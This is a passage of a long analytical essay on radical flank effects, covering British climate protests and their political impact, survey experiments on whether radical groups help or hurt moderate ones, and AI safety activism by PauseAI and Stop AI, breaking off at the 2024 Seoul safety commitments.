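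Climate Assembly UK brought together 110 members of the public in 2020. Its final report recommended an ambitious strategy for reaching the target that Parliament had already set. Extinction Rebellion (XR) had wanted an assembly with the power to decide, but this one was closer to a large consultation. Opponents of climate policy still associated it with the protesters. *The UK Climate Assembly* (Pile, 2021), a pamphlet for the Global Warming Policy Forum, called the assembly's conveners political campaigners and included a section on XR.

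### What politicians said about the protests

The most direct evidence comes from Nisbett, Spaiser and colleagues' *Climate action or delay* (2025). They trained a computer model to sort arguments in British parliamentary debates from 2017 to 2022 into three kinds: moral arguments for climate action, arguments for denial or delay, and economic or technical arguments for action. They then compared changes in these arguments with the timing of protests, and interviewed politicians and civil servants.

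Moral arguments increased during the protests of 2018 and 2019 and became the most common kind. The interviewees agreed that there had been a shift, and that protest had "aided" both the net zero law and Labour's Green New Deal, which the party launched in March 2019. That launch came before the April blockades, so only earlier protests, such as the school strikes, could have helped it. The IPCC report also gave MPs a new reason for alarm just before the protests began, so the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim than "aided".

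According to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where one of the study's authors works, all three kinds of argument, including those for delay, increased when protests took place, though moral arguments increased most. Arguments for delay were often replies to the moral ones. The Conservatives were split between the two positions, and by the end of the period those favouring delay were gaining ground.

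For *Sustaining the political mandate for climate action* (2023), Westlake and Willis interviewed 14 sitting MPs and one former MP between November 2022 and March 2023. They could compare the answers with those from a 2018 study by Willis's university, which was based on interviews with 23 current and former MPs and is described in Green Alliance's *Building a political mandate for climate action* (2021). In 2018, most of the MPs interviewed saw climate change as an outsider's issue, and some feared that colleagues would think them "freaks" or "zealots". By 2023, nearly all the interviewees saw it as mainstream.

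The MPs attributed the change to stronger science, greater concern among voters and the falling cost of renewable energy. Westlake and Willis credit XR and the school strikes with pushing the issue up the agenda, but protest is not among the reasons they report MPs giving. Protest may still have influenced MPs by raising voters' concern. During the two weeks of disruption in April 2019, the share of people who named the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from about 18 to 28 percent, according to polling cited in Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*. MPs may have noticed more letters from constituents without asking what had prompted them.

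When the MPs did mention protesters, it was mostly to distinguish themselves from them. Some used the science to defend a slow, "pragmatic" pace against what they saw as the protesters' radical views. One said that a "very shrill tone just turns people off" and could discourage colleagues from arguing for difficult changes. Westlake (2025), in *Politicians now talk of climate ‘pragmatism’ to delay action*, quotes another MP who laughed at campaigns for net zero by 2025 or 2030 and predicted "a revolution in Britain" if anyone tried it. Later in the same interview, that MP admitted that Britain needed to do more.

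Compared with the protesters, the climate experts looked reasonable, but so did MPs who were doing less than the experts advised. Haines's theory doesn't quite anticipate this contrast effect. Several of these MPs admired the Climate Change Committee, and one called the system of carbon budgets "extraordinarily impressive". Yet the Committee had repeatedly told the government that it had no credible plan to meet its targets.

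Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this was, and MPs who agree to talk about climate change for an hour probably care more about it than most MPs do. Neither study included interviews with members of the Committee, who would know best whether the protests had made ministers easier to persuade.

### Insulate Britain

In September 2021 an offshoot of XR called Insulate Britain began sitting down on motorways around London. It was at least as disruptive as XR, but it asked for something experts had long recommended, because Britain's homes leak heat and insulating them cuts emissions and bills. The group wanted the government to pay to insulate all social housing by 2025 and to produce, within four months, a legally binding plan to do the same for every home by 2030, according to Impakter's *Insulate Britain necessary or counterproductive*.

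Within three weeks of the start of Insulate Britain's protests, half of Britons strongly opposed them and 73 percent thought the group was hurting its own cause, The London Economic reported. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, agreed with the public. In February 2022 the group announced that it had failed.

That November the government announced what became the £1 billion Great British Insulation Scheme. The group's funder, Climate Emergency Fund, takes this as proof of success. Its *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* says that Labour added insulation to its core platform in April 2022, and that the press reported in June that ministers were considering a scheme, which one aide suggested calling "Insulate Britain".

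All of these events came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and energy prices soared. UKERC's *Building Energy Efficiency and Climate Change Policy Inertia* describes the government's measures in this period as responses to the energy crisis. Even before the invasion, households were facing a rise of £693 a year in their bills, and the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' lobby, had joined charities in asking for a national insulation programme. Given these pressures, the government might well have paid for some insulation even without the motorway protests.

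The Commons Social Change Library, which publishes material for campaigners, summarises a 2025 review of 50 studies of climate activism by Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues at Yale. Mentions of home insulation in the media and in Parliament rose significantly after Insulate Britain's blockades. The researchers suggest a 10 percent chance that the group brought the policy forward by about a year, which averages out to about five weeks. The evidence for the rise in attention is stronger, although gas prices were already climbing that autumn, which would have had MPs discussing heating anyway.

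The scheme was also tiny compared with the demand. A billion pounds is about £35 for each home in Britain, and the scheme followed years of cuts. In 2015 the government had restricted help with insulation to poorer and vulnerable households, which, along with other changes, cut the number of measures installed each year by about 70 percent, according to Resilience.

Insulate Britain is fairly good evidence against the fear that a hated group will make politicians avoid its cause. Most people thought the protesters were damaging their cause, but within about a year both main parties had moved towards supporting insulation.

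### Two laws against disruptive protest

The protests had a much clearer effect on protest law than on climate law. In July 2019 the think tank Policy Exchange published *Extremism Rebellion*, which portrayed XR as an extremist group and called for stronger police powers. Four years later Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, said that the think tank's work had helped the government draft its legislation.

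The government introduced the first bill in March 2021, and it became the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act in April 2022. Under the Act, police in England and Wales can restrict a demonstration because of its noise, and can set start and finish times for a static protest as they already could for a march. The Act replaced the common-law offence of public nuisance with a statutory one that carries up to ten years in prison. It also raised the maximum penalty for obstructing a highway from a £1,000 fine to imprisonment.

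The Home Office argued that the existing law, from 1986, could not cope with newer tactics such as gluing and mass blockades. It also complained of the cost of policing, which came to £37 million for XR's two big London protests in 2019. The dates support the claim in Waging Nonviolence's article that XR led to the bill, but not its claim that Insulate Britain did, since Insulate Britain started six months after the bill. Insulate Britain's motorway protests influenced the bill's later contents. Priti Patel, the home secretary, responded to them by promising tougher penalties for disrupting a motorway and a new offence of interfering with key infrastructure.

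Patel added several of these measures to the bill in November 2021, when it was already in the House of Lords, which rejected most of them. The government put them into a new bill within months. The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to "lock on", which means attaching yourself to a person, an object or the ground in a way that could cause serious disruption. It also created offences of tunnelling and of interfering with roads, railways and energy sites. Police gained powers to search people for protest equipment, in some areas without suspicion, and courts can now ban repeat offenders from protests. Suella Braverman, Patel's successor, presented the bill as protection for the public against a selfish minority.

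Roger Hallam, the XR co-founder who had predicted six billion deaths, was among those imprisoned. In July 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years for conspiring to cause a public nuisance by planning to block the M25 motorway. The Court of Appeal later reduced the sentence to four years.

The noise rules and the restrictions on static protests apply to every demonstration, including those of moderate groups that have never blocked a road. This is the clearest negative radical flank effect in the British case, and it harms moderates even if nobody thinks less of them. The climate advisers faced no similar restrictions. Police arrested some scientists who protested, but the Committee kept publishing its reports as before.

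### The advisers' standing, and net zero by 2026

The Committee's position was secure before the protests. According to Dudley's (2024) doctoral thesis on its influence, government reviews in 2014 and 2018 considered merging it with a department, and both decided to keep it independent. Some people consulted in 2014 had warned it not to stray into lobbying, but after 2018 it became much more demanding. It gave Parliament 37 recommendations on cutting emissions in 2009, 135 in 2020 and 327 in 2022.

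Researchers at the Centre for Climate Change and Social Transformations studied how the government treated the Committee's advice and found that it was more likely to accept recommendations that had been repeated. In *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), they advise expert bodies to keep repeating recommendations and to address each to one department with the power to act on it. If they are right, some policies that look like responses to protest may have come from advice that ministers had already heard several times.

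British climate politics shifted in 2023, when Sunak's government promised to reach net zero in a "pragmatic, proportionate and realistic way" and without forcing people to make costly changes to their cars or boilers. Ministers used the MPs' language of pragmatism in their formal reply to the Committee, *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) 2023 Annual Progress Report*, which is the source of the quoted phrase. In 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said that "bullies" had pushed the 2050 target, and that October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which would remove the Committee's legal basis. The leaders of Reform UK, a right-wing party, were also hostile to net zero.

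XR probably deserves little of the blame for this. Opponents argued mainly about cost, and the Committee had lost control of how the public understood its figures. One witness told a House of Commons committee that the public put the price of net zero at 140 times the Committee's estimate. XR's blockades did not affect the price of heat pumps, though the policies that followed the 2019 law did. The advisers' standing rose with both main parties until about 2023, then fell sharply with one of them.

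Labour, in government since 2024, kept the target while supporting a new runway at Heathrow. In January 2026 it published a £15 billion plan for insulation, solar panels and heat pumps, fifteen times the size of the 2022 scheme (CAST, *Labour’s Warm Homes Plan*). XR's own deadline had passed a few weeks earlier. Extinction Rebellion UK declared in *Extinction Rebellion ‘Closes the Door’ on government inaction over 1.5°C target* (2025) that "1.5°C is dead" and invited the public to rebel anyway. In July 2026 Lucas Geese, who studies MPs at the Tyndall Centre, a climate research body, reported at the centre's *Public seminar on politician and public support for decarbonisation* (2026) that MPs and the public still overestimated how much time was left to limit warming.

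## Experiments on whether radical groups help or hurt moderate ones

Too much else was happening in British politics for anyone to be sure what the government would have done without the blockades. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to read different versions of a news story and comparing their answers. Since 2020 psychologists and sociologists have run many such experiments, most of them about climate protest. Nearly all the results show that radical groups make themselves unpopular, but they conflict on whether moderate groups gain or lose support.

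### The activist's dilemma

In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments on several movements, including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion ones. Participants who read about extreme protest, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, supported the movement less than those who read about milder protest. In five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their politics. They judged the extreme protest immoral, and felt less connected to the protesters and identified less with them.

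Protesters face a dilemma because the tactics that attract attention also lose supporters. A movement with several groups might escape it if a radical group drew the attention and the dislike while a moderate group won sympathy. That works only if the dislike stays with the radicals. Feinberg and Willer later tested this with the sociologist Brent Simpson.

### Tactics against demands

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. The climate experiment, with 1,656 participants, is stronger because the researchers registered their analysis in advance and allowed for an effect in either direction.

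Every participant read about two invented groups. The researchers wrote four versions of the description of one group, Climate Action Today, varying its demands and its tactics separately. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

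Participants then read about Global Warming Warning, a group that taught the public about the scientific consensus, used research to develop advice for particular communities, lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully. They rated their support for it on a 100-point scale. Everyone read the same description of this group, so any systematic difference in its ratings had to come from what people had read about Climate Action Today.

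| Climate Action Today's tactics | Support for Global Warming Warning when Climate Action Today's demands were moderate | Support when its demands were radical |
|---|---|---|
| Marches and teach-ins | 68.44 | 70.19 |
| Property damage and stone-throwing | 73.52 | 72.80 |

Overall, support for Global Warming Warning averaged 73.15 among people who had read about stone-throwers and 69.31 among those who had read about marchers. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so the gap of 3.84 points is about 0.14 standard deviations. If one person were drawn at random from each half, the one who had read about stone-throwers would be more supportive about 54 times in 100. Willingness to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events rose by a similar amount.

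In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale but lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times as much.

Radical demands made almost no difference. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust what a group does more than its mission statement, which it can write to make itself look good. But their evidence that demands don't matter is weaker than it looks. Participants rated the stone-throwing 46 points more radical than the marches, but rated the one-year deadline only 26 points more radical than the 15-year one. If the moderate group's gain depends on how extreme the other group looks, the radical demand should have produced a gain of about two points, which chance could hide with about 830 people on each side of the comparison. In the animal rights experiment, radical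 demands did lead people to identify more with the moderate group. The legislators who gave married women property rights also responded to other women's larger demands, so it is too early to conclude that only tactics matter.

The answers fit the contrast effect. People who had read about stone-throwing rated Global Warming Warning's own tactics as less radical (14.94 against 19.14) and identified with the group more (59.02 against 53.78). In the researchers' statistical model, these two differences accounted for the gain in support. However, the researchers measured both factors without manipulating them, so some people may have liked the group first and identified with it as a result.

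The researchers also found traces of guilt by association. Reading about the radicals led participants to think that other people would support the moderates, and participants who believed this tended to support the moderates more themselves. After the researchers adjusted for this belief, the remaining effect of the radicals on support for the moderates was negative. Contrast and guilt by association may therefore operate at the same time, with contrast the stronger effect in this setting.

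Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their setting made participants more likely to contrast the two groups. They read about both within minutes of each other, and both were named. Someone who hears about a blockade in spring and a lobbying group in autumn may have forgotten which organisation did what.

### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

From 7 to 11 November 2022, protesters from the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, knew the dates beforehand and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November. YouGov surveyed the same people again from 14 November, and 1,415 replied. The moderate group in the survey was Friends of the Earth, a well-known environmental organisation.

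The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most tended to show larger gains in support for Friends of the Earth and in identification with it. The study later appeared in a scientific journal as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

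The survey had no control group, because researchers could not keep some people from seeing the news. The United Nations climate talks, COP27, also ran from 6 to 18 November, and Social Change Lab credits them with most of the rise in support for climate policies over that fortnight. It argues that Just Stop Oil had a separate effect, because growing awareness of the group was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. This is reasonable, since people who had simply followed more climate news should have become more supportive of both. But the people who learned about Just Stop Oil may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not measure.

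Even if greater awareness of Just Stop Oil increased support for Friends of the Earth, the effect was tiny. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each additional point was associated with 0.09 points more support, so awareness would explain a rise of about 0.02 points. Average support rose by 0.06 points, which means about two-thirds of the increase would have come from something else.

The awareness figures are also unreliable. After the protests, 92 percent of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, up from 87 percent. But a member of the research team told a reader that about 60 percent had claimed to know of an organisation that did not exist. Such false claims matter less for changes over time, because someone who always says yes will do so in both surveys. The survey may also have influenced respondents, since its questions put the two groups side by side, much as Simpson's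 experiments did.

There were signs of polarisation. People who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth tended to be less supportive of climate policies the more they knew about Just Stop Oil, and people who felt a strong connection tended to be more supportive. The pattern was very clear when the researchers compared different people, but when they looked at how each person had changed over the fortnight, it was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

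The campaign also did not make people more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. When Just Stop Oil blocked oil depots earlier that year, Social Change Lab's three polls of about 2,000 people each found that support for climate policies did not fall and willingness to act rose. Social Change Lab suspects that the public saw blocking the oil industry as more legitimate than trapping ordinary drivers.

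### Where the moderates gained little or nothing

The largest experiment produced the opposite result. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation* describes a survey of 8,001 people, representative of the French population, with a preregistered analysis. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Extreme protest reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests caused larger losses. The moderate protest group gained no support.

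The researchers probably did not miss a small gain. If they divided the sample evenly, about 1,600 people read each version, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time. Their results might differ from Simpson's because of the country, the kinds of protest or the comparison, since Simpson's control participants read about a second peaceful group. No one has tested these explanations against each other.

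*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two smaller experiments with different results. British participants read about a university that had cut the number of sustainable dishes at its events. In two versions of the story, a student group called PlanetVeg protested peacefully, while a second group, SuperGreens, either did the same or harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful, a difference of half a standard deviation.

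The American participants read about two groups opposed to fracking. This time the moderates' gain in support was small enough to be chance, but the contrast with a peaceful ally lowered support for the radicals. A group that rioted and vandalised the mayor's house scored 2.70 for support when its ally was also violent and 1.91 when its ally was peaceful. Participants who already sympathised with environmentalism did support the moderates more when their ally was radical, while sceptics hardly responded.

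The British result also doesn't fit the mechanism that Simpson and colleagues proposed, in which a radical group helps a moderate one by making it look less extreme. Participants supported and identified with PlanetVeg more when it appeared beside the violent group than beside a peaceful one, yet they also rated it slightly more extreme (2.32 against 2.08).

Kane's *Replication of The Radical Flank* (2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found practically no gain for PlanetVeg. The sample was large enough to detect a gain of half a standard deviation, but reliably detecting one as small as Simpson's would require about 1,600 people.

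These five results conflict less than they seem to. The table gives each gain in standard deviations, with a rough 95 percent margin of error derived from the published figures.

| Experiment | People compared | Gain for the moderates | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
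| Dasch and colleagues, British university | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Dasch and colleagues, American fracking | 305 | 0.16 | −0.07 to 0.38 |
| Kane, repeat of the British experiment | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

A true gain of about 0.14 fits every row except the British one, which is probably an overestimate. The French result suggests that even this small gain does not appear everywhere.

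A German experiment found that a radical protest had no effect on moderates. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 people a report of a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. Depending on the version, the protesters demonstrated in a park, blocked the street, or blocked the street while drivers attacked them. Support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the park demonstration, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with attacks. But the blockade did not change people's feelings towards Fridays for Future, the more moderate school-strike movement, or how likely they were to vote for any of the main parties.

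The participants were online volunteers who leaned male and left-wing and already knew a lot about climate protest. Members of Germany's Last Generation had been gluing themselves to roads for some time. Of the participants who read about the demonstration in the park, 23 percent later said that the protesters had blocked a street. One more news report may not have changed opinions formed over years of coverage, so any effect on Fridays for Future could have happened before the experiment began.

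### What happens to the cause

Even if radicals leave moderate groups unharmed, they could damage a technical safety agenda by turning people against its policies. The French experiment and five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* suggest that radicals do reduce support for policies, but other studies suggest that they do not. In Joly's experiment, the blockade lowered support for the protesters' actions but not for their demands. Schürmann, in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, reports the same pattern from two more German experiments. Blockades and attacks on art did not change support for climate policy, but they reduced sympathy for the movement, mainly on the left, because people on the right had little sympathy to lose.

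Extreme protest may even increase concern about its cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by the psychologist Jarren Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or protesters who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. They judged the blockaders less moral and supported them less, whether the building belonged to a fossil fuel company or was a shop. But in the British experiment, those who read about the blockade were more worried about climate change and more inclined to act on it. Nylund found no sign that dislike of the blockaders reduced support for the wider movement. However, the experiments did not include a separate moderate group, so they did not test how radical protest affects one.

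Two other studies used real protest coverage. For Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, researchers chose 100 British news articles about disruptive environmental protests, favouring those with more readers, and showed each one to about 26 people. The 2,573 readers were more likely than 649 people who had read nothing to mention the environment as an important issue. Clara Vandeweerdt, whose work the University of Copenhagen (2025) describes, also found that coverage of disruptive protest makes people rank climate change as more important, but it can make them less supportive of the specific policy the protesters want. When activists blocked a road to oppose new motorways in Denmark, people who saw the protest became more likely to support the motorways.

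If this holds generally, an expert's proposal is most likely to face a backlash when protesters have adopted it as their slogan. A different measure on the same subject could benefit from the attention without the backlash. Insulate Britain is a partial counterexample, because its own demand gained ground during the energy crisis.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against net zero policies, but that its effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression were more ambiguous.

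### Moderates who disown the radicals

The moderate groups in Simpson's experiments did not comment on the radicals. Real moderate groups usually have to, because journalists ask them. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, none of them activists, that varied how the moderates responded. The moderate group gained from the presence of radicals only when it actively distanced itself from their actions, not when it endorsed them. The explanation resembles Simpson's. People saw the moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more.

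The finding also fits the campaigners for an equal rights amendment in Texas, who won over politicians partly by quarrelling with radicals in public. But the Austrian researchers compared distancing with endorsement, so their results don't show how well a group would do if it said nothing. Simpson's moderates gained support without making any statement. In Dasch's American experiment, the article said the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, but the moderates' gain was not significant. The split may have reminded readers of what the groups had in common.

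Distancing also has drawbacks that a survey of non-activists cannot measure. A moderate group that condemns radicals may lose members who admire them and any informal cooperation with them, such as the warning that Peter Staley of ACT UP gave Anthony Fauci before the 1990 occupation. Public condemnation can also draw attention to a connection that people had not noticed.

How the media portray the groups matters as well. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* describes research by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues, who found that German journalists usually reported Fridays for Future's demands but mostly covered Last Generation as a story about extremism and crime. Most outlets therefore distinguished between the two groups, while right-wing populist outlets tended to portray all climate protesters as criminals. Readers of those right-wing outlets would have had less reason to see Fridays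 for Future as the moderate alternative.

### When violence reverses the effect

Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on radical flank effects in 2025. According to the University of Hamburg's summary, radical groups usually raise or lower support for moderates, and many studies find that moderates gain. When radicals use violence, however, "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely", and the backlash often reaches the moderates as well. Moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, as long as people can understand the radicals' concerns and do not think their actions cross a moral line, as violence against people does.

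The experiments do not fit this rule neatly. Simpson's stone-throwers and the student group that injured a guard were both violent, yet the moderates beside them gained support. The evidence of harm comes mostly from real events. Dasch and colleagues cite research showing that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and that the Green Party won fewer votes near the sites of environmental sabotage. Omar Wasow found that violent protest in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans.

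Differences between real violence and a short story about it could explain the discrepancy. Participants in an experiment learn exactly which group threw the stones. During a riot, bystanders often cannot tell who started it, and opponents have an incentive to blame the whole movement. Fear probably matters too, because reading about an imaginary riot does not put anyone's neighborhood at risk. Violence may therefore harm moderates most when the public cannot separate them from those responsible, though this is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways, and there are exceptions. According to research that Dasch and colleagues also cite, conservatives were more supportive of the main policy goals of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests if a mixture of violent and nonviolent protests had taken place near them.

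The protest tactics people consider immoral also vary between countries. Meyer suspects that blocking roads did as much damage in Germany as violence would elsewhere, because Germans treat the car as a "sacred cow".

### From survey respondents to officials

Like the studies of protesting scientists, all of these studies sampled the public. Legislators may know the moderate group's staff and have read its proposals, so they may learn little about it from a blockade. They may also have a motive to treat the groups as one if they want an excuse to reject a proposal. British MPs used the protesters to make their own slower pace look sensible, a response that no survey experiment included as an option. Legislators are also unlikely to notice a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in the public's support for a campaign group.

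The experiments also measured opinions only minutes after people had read a text, and the motorway survey covered about two weeks. Responses to a single news story reveal little about the effects of a campaign that lasts for years. Social Change Lab says in *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* that disruptive animal rights protests provoked a backlash at first, but that its other research suggests the backlash does not last. Any gain moderates get from being compared with disruptive groups might fade just as quickly. But officials make some decisions within days of a protest, when even a temporary change in opinion could matter.

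The moderates in these studies were campaign groups, not technical advisers whose influence depends on seeming impartial. Global Warming Warning comes closest to an expert body because it based its recommendations on research, but it also organised petitions and demonstrations, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they trusted its science. The experiments on scientists' credibility did measure trust, but they concerned scientists who had joined or endorsed a protest, or campaigned themselves. None of these researchers tested how a radical protest affects experts who share its cause but take no part in it. Those experts might gain from the contrast with the protesters or suffer from the association.

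Most of the evidence also comes from climate change, an issue the public knows well and one with many established organisations. Social Change Lab thinks the positive effect probably works best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. In a newer field such as AI safety, many people may hear of radical groups before any moderate ones, and so have nothing to contrast the radicals with.

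## AI safety researchers, PauseAI and Stop AI, 2023–2025

Until 2023, almost everyone who worked on the dangers of advanced AI was at a company, university, think tank or government office. PauseAI, which started that year, held lawful protests outside AI companies, and Stop AI, which followed in 2024, chained OpenAI's front door shut. By late 2025, people in the field were publicly arguing about whether protesters would win safety proposals a better hearing or discredit them.

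### The inside game

People in AI safety call their usual strategy the "inside game". Some research safety at frontier labs, some work on policy in government, and others lobby from think tanks. A report by Social Change Lab, which had studied Just Stop Oil, called this kind of advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*).

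AI researchers had unusual leverage because companies could not easily replace them. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes successes like this to the researchers' shared culture and to the shortage of people with their skills. Belfield thought their influence might shrink, though not disappear, as the terms of the debate became fixed and the subject became more political.

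The larger gains came in government. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 included transparency rules. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading labs to test models, and other countries created similar bodies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included requirements for transparency and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. According to Transformer, safety advocates in regulatory bodies had pushed for both requirements. Inside the labs, researchers won large allocations of computing power for work on keeping AI under control.

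Much of this proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law. In August 2025 a network of campaign funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose others. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The British institute survived, but no law required companies to give it their models, and in 2025 Google released a model before the institute had received it.

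### PauseAI and the split

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 and recruited its first members through an online chat server. It took its central demand, a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published that March. The leaders of its two best-known national groups had backgrounds in the communities they were trying to influence. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, is an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate at Oxford. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was an animal welfare activist and came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and funds much of AI safety.

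PauseAI mostly held small protests outside company offices. Elmore explained the low turnout by saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The group does not let members do anything illegal in its name. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that, according to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal direct action.

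Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on developing AI, while PauseAI wants a halt until developers can show their systems are safe. Both demands are radical, but PauseAI uses ordinary tactics and Stop AI uses radical ones. A third group, ControlAI, has lobbied British politicians to sign a statement about the risk of extinction and once flew a blimp over an AI summit, but it holds no demonstrations.

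Stop AI was as hostile to AI safety insiders as to the companies. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI. Members also attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning for longer than almost anybody that AI could kill everyone. A legislator who had heard of neither Stop AI nor the research community might have mistaken one for an arm of the other, though no well-informed person could have.

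### Chains, fasts and a lockdown

On 22 February 2025 Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down outside, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office. Police arrested three people, including Reichstadter. In early November an employee of the public defender's office climbed on stage at an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial.

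The court postponed the trial of three activists, which was due to start later that month. On the courthouse steps, Reichstadter said he was willing to do "whatever it nonviolently takes" because his children's lives were at stake (Levy, 2025). Wynd Kaufmyn, then 68, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 a jury found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse during a riot (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 2026). She went to jail for 14 days that August (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026).

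Before the trial, Kaufmyn was prepared to serve time if it helped spread the warning, but it does not seem to have helped. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes "scattered media attention" and a campaign that struggled to gain traction in the city even as public anger about data centres and the risks of AI grew. That anger might have helped moderate groups, but little of it seems due to Stop AI.

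In September 2025 a few activists tried a lawful tactic that was harder to ignore than a one-day rally. Three people, including Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside AI company offices. A Stop AI member fasted outside Anthropic's, and Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi had found a short PauseAI protest frustrating and thought that companies responded to people who came every day and were "actually being annoying". Climate hunger strikers had usually addressed governments, but these strikers addressed the labs. None of the labs, which did not answer to voters and had a strong commercial reason to continue, paused development.

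On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that the company and the authorities linked to a Stop AI activist. Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and had assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group had warned the authorities and the AI companies because it feared he would attack OpenAI's staff. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned him.

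The lockdown shows how quickly one person can create problems for other groups. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding, but Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a 2024 protest with the man Stop AI had named. Transformer also published a guide to help readers tell the groups apart. After PauseAI supporters complained about the label "anti-AI", it had to amend the guide to make clear that not all of the groups opposed every form of AI. If a specialist publication can blur the groups, a busy politician can too. The firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026 made the problem far more serious.

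### Google DeepMind's promise

PauseAI's best-documented campaign was about whether Google had kept a promise to test its models and tell the public how it did so.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies, Google among them, had agreed to a set of voluntary safety commitments. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, and the dispute concerned three of them:

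- Paragraph I commits companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They should consider evaluations by outsiders, including governments, "as appropriate".
- Paragraph VII commits them to be open about how they do this, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- Paragraph VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks.

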